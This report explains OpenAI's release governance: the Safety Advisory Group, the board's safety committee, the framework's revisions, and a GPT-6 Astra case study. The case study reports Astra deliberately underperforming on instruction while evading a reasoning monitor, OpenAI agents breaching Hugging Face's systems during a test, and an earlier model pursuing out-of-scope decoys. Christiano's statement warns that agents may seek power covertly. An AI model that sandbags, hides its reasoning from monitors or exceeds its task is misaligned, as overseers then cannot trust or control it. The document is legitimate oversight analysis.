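# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Board's Safety and Security Committee

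## How a release decision passes through the advisory group, the chief executive and the board

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for judging whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe, and what protections must be in place before the company releases it. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

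Each of these areas has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, for example, it could give a person with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model with Critical capability creates a risk of severe harm that has no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, weighs the evidence on whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024,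 oversees the decision.

### From the first tests to a recommendation

The first step is to determine whether the framework covers the model. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents for internal use only if they substantially advance the frontier, and changes to an older model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone can run it). In unclear cases, the advisory group has the final say. This is one of the few decisions the group makes itself rather than advising on. Another is whether to approve the threat models, the written accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, on which the thresholds are based.

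Every covered model then goes through a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical capability. To try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, the testers use its strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses a question on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

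The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the advisory group reviews. The group weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it recommends that OpenAI put the corresponding safeguards in place and assess them. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend nothing further. It can instead ask for a "deep dive" to gather evidence that takes more time and money, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or assessments by outside evaluators.

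For a model over a threshold, OpenAI staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how severe harm could occur in this deployment, matches each route to harm with safeguards, gives evidence of how well those work, and estimates the residual risk that remains with them in place. Two kinds of route need separate treatment: a malicious user could get the model to help, or a misaligned model could pursue harmful ends on its own. For example, having the model refuse dangerous questions protects against malicious users, while limiting its internet access restricts what a misaligned one can do.

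The advisory group then has three options. It can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can request more testing of the safeguards. Or it can find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones, or a different form of release, such as access for trusted customers only. Version 2 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", and its appendix of safeguards is expressly illustrative rather than a checklist, so the standard depends on the group's judgement. The group also considers what other developers have already released, on the reasoning that a dangerous capability adds less risk when it is available elsewhere. It is also to "strive" for the least disruptive recommendations that still mitigate the risk.

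A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

### The decision, the board and the fast track

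All of the group's recommendations go to OpenAI Leadership, which in the framework means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person decides whether the release goes ahead and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI Leadership may reject the group's advice or decide without the group. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a release by withholding its recommendation.

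The board oversees the chief executive's decisions through its safety committee, which has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership. As the procedure is worded, the board itself, not the committee, may then reverse a decision or order a different course. The procedure does not require a release to wait for either body, so the chief executive's approval is enough to launch a model unless the board intervenes.

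Staff can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently if a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because OpenAI has learned something new about a model's safety. The group's chair coordinates with OpenAI Leadership on any immediate response. The clause on urgent reports sets no deadline and does not mention the board.

### Who sits on the advisory group

OpenAI Leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a divided group still produces one recommendation. OpenAI expects the post of chair to rotate. The person who receives the group's advice therefore chooses its members every year, which is a large part of the later dispute over independence.

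OpenAI describes the group's members in general terms, and neither version of the framework names any of them. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) called the group "a cross-functional body" that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. Two months later, when it announced version 2, the company referred to "internal safety leaders".

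The press has named one member of the group, Sandhini Agarwal, who was its chair in April 2025 and had been at OpenAI for five years. That month it emerged that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left his role as OpenAI's head of preparedness for an internship on a healthcare team inside the company. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported that a spokesperson told the publication Obsolete that OpenAI had restructured its safety organisation and put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Terms last one year and the chair rotates, so Agarwal may well have handed over the post since.

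### What changed between the 2023 and 2025 texts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already included the advisory group, the chief executive's final say, the clause on filibustering and the board's power to reverse decisions. Version 2 mostly changes what reaches the board and who checks the work from outside. The table compares the two versions.

| Matter | December 2023 | April 2025 |
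|---|---|---|
| Appointing the group and its chair | OpenAI Leadership, in consultation with the board | OpenAI Leadership; no mention of consultation |
| Regular reporting | A monthly report to the group, OpenAI Leadership and the board | No periodic report; the group reviews reports deployment by deployment |
| Papers for the board | The board receives documentation without having to ask, and the chair shares each case with it | The safety committee has visibility into processes and can require reports |
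| Reversing a decision | The board may reverse it or order another course | Unchanged |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations and mitigations, at intervals the group sets or on request | Third parties test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and good testing is available |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommended minimum | OpenAI "deprioritizes" them in favour of continuous testing of safeguards |

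The most consequential difference between the two versions concerns the papers sent to the board. Both versions mention visibility for the board and let it require reports, but only the 2023 version also required that documents be sent to it unasked. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version, quotes OpenAI's announcement that the group would send all reports "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors". Under Version 2, staff may still send papers out of habit, but a director who relies on the text alone has to know that a case exists before asking about it.

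Some of the older commitments were qualified. The group's chair, OpenAI Leadership or the board could change how often the monthly report was made, and OpenAI's worked examples of an audit applied only if qualified and effective auditors could be found. Version 2 also added provisions for staff to request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation, and to report suspected breaches through a formal channel. The group may also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence before it. However, the list of key changes at the back of version 2 includes the end of the drills but not the end of the monthly report, the consultation over appointments or the papers provided without a request.

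Another change gave the advisory group's judgement more weight. In 2023 OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations, and could release only a model that scored medium or below afterwards. It got the second score by rerunning the same tests on the protected model. In version 2 OpenAI calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard directly. This is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse will fail a capability test even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. But release now depends on whether the advisory group is confident in the safeguards, rather than on a score.

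The Preparedness team was the named author of the monthly report. It also ran the tests and drafted the cases that went to the advisory group. The appendix on decision-making in version 2 does not mention the team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

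### A worked case: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company has placed at the Critical level, in this case for cybersecurity, and OpenAI published enough to trace most of the steps in the release decision. The review process clearly applied to Astra because it was a frontier model meant for release.

The biological tests are a clear example of indicative thresholds at work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document that reports the model's safety tests, gives four tests for High capability:

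- On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%.
- On errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, the threshold was 36.4% and Astra scored 48.4%.
- On errors in published protocols, the threshold was 54% and Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct answers.
- On the tacit knowledge of people who do such work, the threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had refused many questions. With each refusal counted as correct, the score rose to 90%.

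Astra passed three of the four tests, one of them only after the adjustment, and OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI "precautionarily" treated Astra as High. Astra fell short of every threshold on four harder tests for Critical biological capability. OpenAI placed it below High in AI self-improvement.

The finding on cybersecurity, the contested area, came in two stages. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on evidence from the past few days, the company could not rule out Critical capability. In later tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new set from 20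 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. On this set, Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, the kind of work version 2 classes as a deep dive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model chained attacks to break out of the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the machine when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. The expert results seem to be the stronger evidence, because the definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in real, well-protected systems, and a benchmark of known flaws measures that only indirectly.

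OpenAI describes safeguards against each of the two routes covered in the Safeguards Report. To guard against malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. To guard against misaligned action by the model itself, it added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In a simulated test with decoy targets outside the assigned task, Sol without its production safeguards went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI judged that these measures "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", the wording of the test the advisory group must apply.

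The system card describes some of the risk that remained. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately and hide it, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time on a test of dangerous knowledge. The same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. If the model tried this covertly, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows that it is capable of this but is only weak evidence that it would do it unprompted. Under version 2, OpenAI Leadership is responsible for accepting a risk of this kind.

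Whether OpenAI followed the rule for development is harder to judge. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, but version 2 describes such controls only for High. On 7 August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of a new list of controls and let the rest continue. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. If the 7 August list counts as a Critical standard, the partial pause complied with the rule; otherwise, the rule required a full halt. OpenAI did not set out in full what it requires for Critical cyber capability until 1 September, two days before the release.

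OpenAI's published statements about Astra do not describe what the advisory group did. The system card gives Astra's capability levels in a sentence that begins "we determined", and neither the post of 7 August nor that of 1 September mentions the group, OpenAI Leadership or the safety committee. Readers can see the evidence and the conclusion, but not what the group recommended, whether its members agreed, or when the directors learned of the case. Version 2 does not oblige OpenAI to publish any of this. It commits the company to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for the decision, but the record of the group's own reasoning is an internal document.

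### Revisions since April 2025

Under version 2, OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year. Any change follows the same process as a release, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI Leadership decides. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices correspond to legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It also has sections on who is responsible for managing risk and how the document may change. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

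Astra then reached the Critical level with version 2 still in force. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's post declaring Astra safe enough to release still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and said the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. This framework may or may not be the promised revision. OpenAI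 does not appear to have published a version 3 since, so the April 2025 procedure remains the latest public account of who decides.

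## The case that the board can stop a release

OpenAI has described the board's power over releases in its Preparedness Framework, in a September 2024 announcement, and in commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Version 2 of the framework lets the board reverse the chief executive's decision. Under the 2025 commitments, the safety committee, which began with much less power, can itself halt a release, even one that the risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI, the two attorneys general and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, argue that this power is a real check because it belongs to people outside the company's management and OpenAI can no longer weaken it without telling a regulator.

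### From giving advice to overseeing launches

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The committee's role was at first only advisory. OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board.

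Five employees also sat on the committee: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. With Altman, that meant six of the nine original members worked for OpenAI. The obvious objection is that the heads of the safety teams would be assessing safeguards their own teams had built, and Altman would be helping to oversee releases he approved. OpenAI promised to consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but did not make them members.

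Two new directors from outside the company then joined the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later, while Altman and Taylor were still members. OpenAI cited his research on testing how robust AI models are.

OpenAI changed the committee at the end of the 90-day review. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, the company said the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed. Altman's exit addressed the most serious part of the objection, because the person who approves releases no longer sat on the committee that reviews them.

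OpenAI's announcement also said that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This wording leaves open whether the committee can order a delay alone or needs the rest of the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) suggests that it can act alone. In it, OpenAI states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, and does not mention the full board. The memorandum traces the committee's powers to a resolution that the board passed unanimously on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. The resolution would settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it.

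The announcement also said that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. This partly makes up for a weakness in version 2 of the framework, which dropped the rule that documents go to the board without a request. If OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise, the committee hears about every major release without having to ask. By the time of the announcement, it had already reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model.

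OpenAI adopted all of the review's other recommendations, which concerned the company more than the board. They included stricter limits on access to internal information, more staff for round-the-clock security, more testing by outside organisations, and a single safety framework with clear criteria for launches. The committee was to approve that framework.

### What the attorneys general required

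OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, in 2019. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority to challenge this. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

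After Jennings and Bonta intervened, OpenAI changed its plan. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its stockholders). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), one of Jennings's aims was to keep the new company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Neither official opposed the restructuring once OpenAI had agreed to their terms, several of which concern the safety committee.

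Under the broadest of these terms, the committee can require safety measures up to "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. If the advisory group found a model to be below High in all three tracked areas and the chief executive approved it, the Preparedness Framework would require no further safeguards, but the committee could still stop the launch. It could also act on a danger that the framework does not track, such as harm to users' mental health.

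The committee is also to have "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Group and the Foundation. This could matter more than the power to halt. Under version 2, a release goes ahead unless the board steps in, even if the board is slow or poorly informed. If the right requires approval before release, OpenAI would have to wait for the committee. OpenAI had to give Bonta's office a copy of the contract but has not published it. The memorandum adds only that the right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, which could mean formal consent to each launch or a standing right to object.

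OpenAI Group's charter also limits what directors may consider on safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose, but on these issues the Group's directors and the members of the safety committee may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director may still support an early release out of a sincere belief that it would benefit humanity. Directors may not approve a risky release because a delay would cost the company money, although that motive would be hard to prove in court.

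The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group. He is therefore the exception to an arrangement in which the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* says this overlap helps the mission and commercial success "advance together" and avoids fragmented governance. The published terms do not explain the exception, but it fits Jennings's aim. Kolter never has to consider the Group's stockholders, whereas its directors must do so whenever the board discusses anything other than safety.

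Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee but has no seat on the Group's board, so he could easily know too little about the Group. He can therefore attend all meetings of that board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He receives the information the Group's directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety and security.

The agreement with the California Attorney General also gives the Foundation some means of making the committee's power effective:

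- The Foundation's board appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
- The Group must supply the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.
- The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the agreement, and neither side can end it alone.

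These terms are the main advance on OpenAI's earlier promises. The company can rewrite the Preparedness Framework whenever it likes, as it did in April 2025, but it cannot withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. However, a change to the committee's authority requires only advance notice to the attorney general, who could object but has no veto under the memorandum.

The campaign Not For Private Gain had urged the attorneys general to intervene in the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but still "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. The campaigners gave most weight to the rule that directors must put the mission ahead of stockholders on safety.

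### Kolter's account of the committee's work

A few days after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He described the committee's remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the theft of model weights and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

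Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" is weaker than the memorandum's "require", though he may have been describing how the committee prefers to work. He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or insisted on changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential, so the public did not know at that point whether the committee had used its powers.

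Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Calvin thought Kolter was a good choice for the job. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or they could be just words on paper.

Kolter testified in May 2026 in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which Kolter says that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more information or data before its "final review" had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported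 the two formal requests.

This testimony, which Kolter gave under oath, is the best public evidence for the committee's power. It indicates that the committee reviews models before launch and that its questions can hold up a release without a formal order. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. The two requests also met no resistance, so they do not show what would happen if a chief executive refused one.

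### The Frontier Governance Framework and the board in Ireland

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's May 2026 document on its legal obligations, gives the committee a much smaller part. It requires OpenAI to present the committee with material updates to the framework "for oversight". The company's legal department manages the updates, and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. The framework does not mention the committee's approval right or its power to halt a release. It refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments.

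The newer framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control over a model, neither of which the Preparedness Framework tracks as its own category. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI must not deploy the model until it has taken further measures.

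California can also fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the newer framework, as Not For Private Gain notes. But the framework does not include the committee's power over releases, so ignoring a decision to halt a model would probably not by itself violate it. Bonta's office would have to rely on the memorandum instead.

OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary with its own board, is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Its directors receive the same material updates as the safety committee and oversee systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, "for EU purposes". In the United States, another subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with California's law, but the framework gives its board no comparable role.

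The safety committee's authority extends to the affiliates that the Foundation controls, so its decision to halt a model should apply in Europe too. It is less clear whether the Irish directors could block the European release of a model that the committee had accepted. OpenAI makes them responsible for oversight but does not explicitly give them the power to stop a release.

### Paul Christiano's appointment and the current members

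On 9 September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, and will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

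Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the Foundation's announcement makes him only an observer at OpenAI Group, without a vote. His position there is therefore the same as Kolter's. No single announcement lists the whole committee, but the September 2024 list and the 2026 appointment together give five members:

| Member | Background | Role on the OpenAI Group board |
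|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer, no vote |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Observer, no vote |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Votes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Votes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Votes |

Six other people vote on the Group's board: Taylor, who chairs it; Altman; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and David Vélez and Robin Vince, chief executives of financial companies whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to both boards in July 2026. A majority of the safety committee therefore also votes on the board of the business it oversees. The mission-only rule and annual training for anyone who sits on both boards are meant to deal with this overlap.

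Christiano's appointment may also meet a deadline. Under the October 2025 terms, the Foundation had a year to add a second director, besides Kolter, with no seat on the Group's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation needs only two such directors, so Christiano's appointment is enough. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count.

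Christiano (2026) gave his reasons the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He sees a "meaningful risk" that AI capabilities will advance so quickly and so soon that people permanently lose control of the technology. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers are his personal judgement and do not come from a model.

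Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement will make the automated researchers better and more numerous, which will speed up the next improvement. Within six months, this could produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also argues that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this risk is more than theoretical.

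He does not think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes the company could lower it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", by strengthening its safeguards, slowing development where necessary, and sharing evidence about the risks. He also said that the other committee members, the rest of the board and the company's leadership take these issues seriously.

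OpenAI can now point to a second technical expert on the committee, Christiano, who has said publicly that the company's current course is not safe enough. But Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked others to judge OpenAI, like every other AI developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". At the time, the main public evidence that the committee had ever held back a model was Kolter's testimony about delays to models he had not publicly identified.

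## The case that the oversight is not independent

Most critics accept that the board formally has the power to stop a release. They object that the people who oversee the chief executive depend on him or the company for their positions or information, or have a stake in the company's success. They also object that outsiders can rarely see whether these people use their powers.

### An advisory group that the chief executive appoints

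Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI wrote that it had set up the advisory group "to provide structured oversight and decision making". Critics reply that a group can hardly oversee the person who appoints its members and can reject its advice or decide without it.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make this argument in the most detail in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object lets people do. For example, a locked gate refuses entry, while a "keep out" sign only requests that people stay away. They classified what each clause of version 2 of the framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses. They found no demands and one refusal, the clause on filibustering, which stops the advisory group from blocking the chief executive. They concluded that the framework allows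 the chief executive to release dangerous models against the group's advice and does not guarantee the resources, independence or time that evaluations need.

The text of version 2 supports this reading of the chief executive's power over the group, but he is still bound by the rest of the policy. OpenAI requires safeguards for High models, so he would break the framework if he released one without any, even though the advisory group could not stop him. He may, however, disagree with the group about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and there is a lot of room for disagreement because the framework sets no fixed standard.

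Coggins and colleagues treat even the explicit requirements as requests, because the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". That could be said of any voluntary policy, so their real objection is that nobody outside management enforces this one. The paper is partly out of date. It discounts the board's oversight because Altman "co-leads" the safety committee, but he had left it a year earlier, as Fortune (2024) reported. The paper also came out shortly before the attorneys general secured their terms on the committee's powers.

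Another of the paper's findings is weaker because OpenAI could already release models of medium capability under the 2023 version. Coggins and colleagues take the removal of the "low" and "medium" ratings from version 2 as encouragement to release such models.

The chief executive has the final say on changes to the Preparedness Framework, so he also decides which dangers the group must examine. In version 2, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, arguing that it needs society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, which makes it harder for advisers to object that a decision in such a case falls short of a standard.

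The best reply is that the group keeps responsibility clear by only advising a named decision-maker. If the group had a veto, the chief executive could blame it for a bad release, and its members could blame each other. Under version 2, one person accepts the residual risk, and the board can reverse that person's decision.

That reply depends on the board finding out about a disagreement. Version 2 does not expressly require anyone to tell the safety committee when the chief executive overrules the group. The board's strongest sanction is to dismiss the chief executive, but its removal of Altman in 2023 was temporary, and Coggins and colleagues count the episode as a failed attempt to hold him to account.

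### How the committee learns of a problem

The safety committee can demand a good deal, including reports from OpenAI Leadership. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the 2025 terms also give the Foundation access to the Group's employees, programming interfaces and related tools. So in principle, the committee could question an engineer or commission its own test of a model instead of relying on a report from management.

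Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation has the staff to oversee OpenAI Group. In November 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert consultants. In September 2026 the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, although the Foundation had hired people for its grantmaking. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

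The campaign also quotes testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, in Musk's lawsuit. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not, called it a "grantmaking organization", and said the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about researchers, so his answer does not rule out a small support staff for the committee. But his description of the nonprofit is odd, because its committee can halt the Group's releases.

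The Group provides the Foundation's staff and services under a contract that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed a budget for the committee or said which outside advisers, if any, it currently retains.

A committee also has to know about a problem before it can ask about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan under which staff assess how serious an incident is and notify "appropriate internal teams". OpenAI must also determine whether the law requires it to report the incident to the authorities. The published description does not mention the safety committee, though the full plan, which is not public, may well include it.

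Employees are another possible source of warnings. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the safety committee and the advisory group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, the committee could lose its earliest warnings. The three are parties to a dispute with OpenAI, and their letter gives no examples of concerns that went unreported. It also contains some evidence for the other side, since Balesni had been discussing his work with board members, which means at least one researcher below management could reach the directors.

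Defenders of the committee can point out that all boards depend heavily on management, and that the remedy is to have directors who know what to ask. Kolter and Christiano have the expertise to do that, and the committee's questions have already delayed some releases.

The committee may also gain a source of information outside management. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot "appears much more restrictive" than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

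On the available evidence, the committee's right to information is broad, but its capacity to use that right is unproven.

### Votes, money and outside jobs

Three of the committee's five members also vote on the board of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain argues that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would find it hard to keep the two roles apart. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the restructuring, objects to the overlap between the two boards as a whole. It concludes that OpenAI met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

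Investors also have some power over the three. Not For Private Gain explains that stockholders can remove directors of the Group by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the Group, so this does not apply to them. The campaign worries that stockholders could use the power against directors who put the mission ahead of returns.

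All five, however, are directors of the Foundation, which held 26% of the Group at the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions on releases.

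The reply is that this money belongs to a charity, not to the directors. The rule that safety decisions may consider only the mission also applies to this money, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the California Attorney General's memorandum also rules out "any other interest". But a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more for humanity, and so treat the money as part of the mission.

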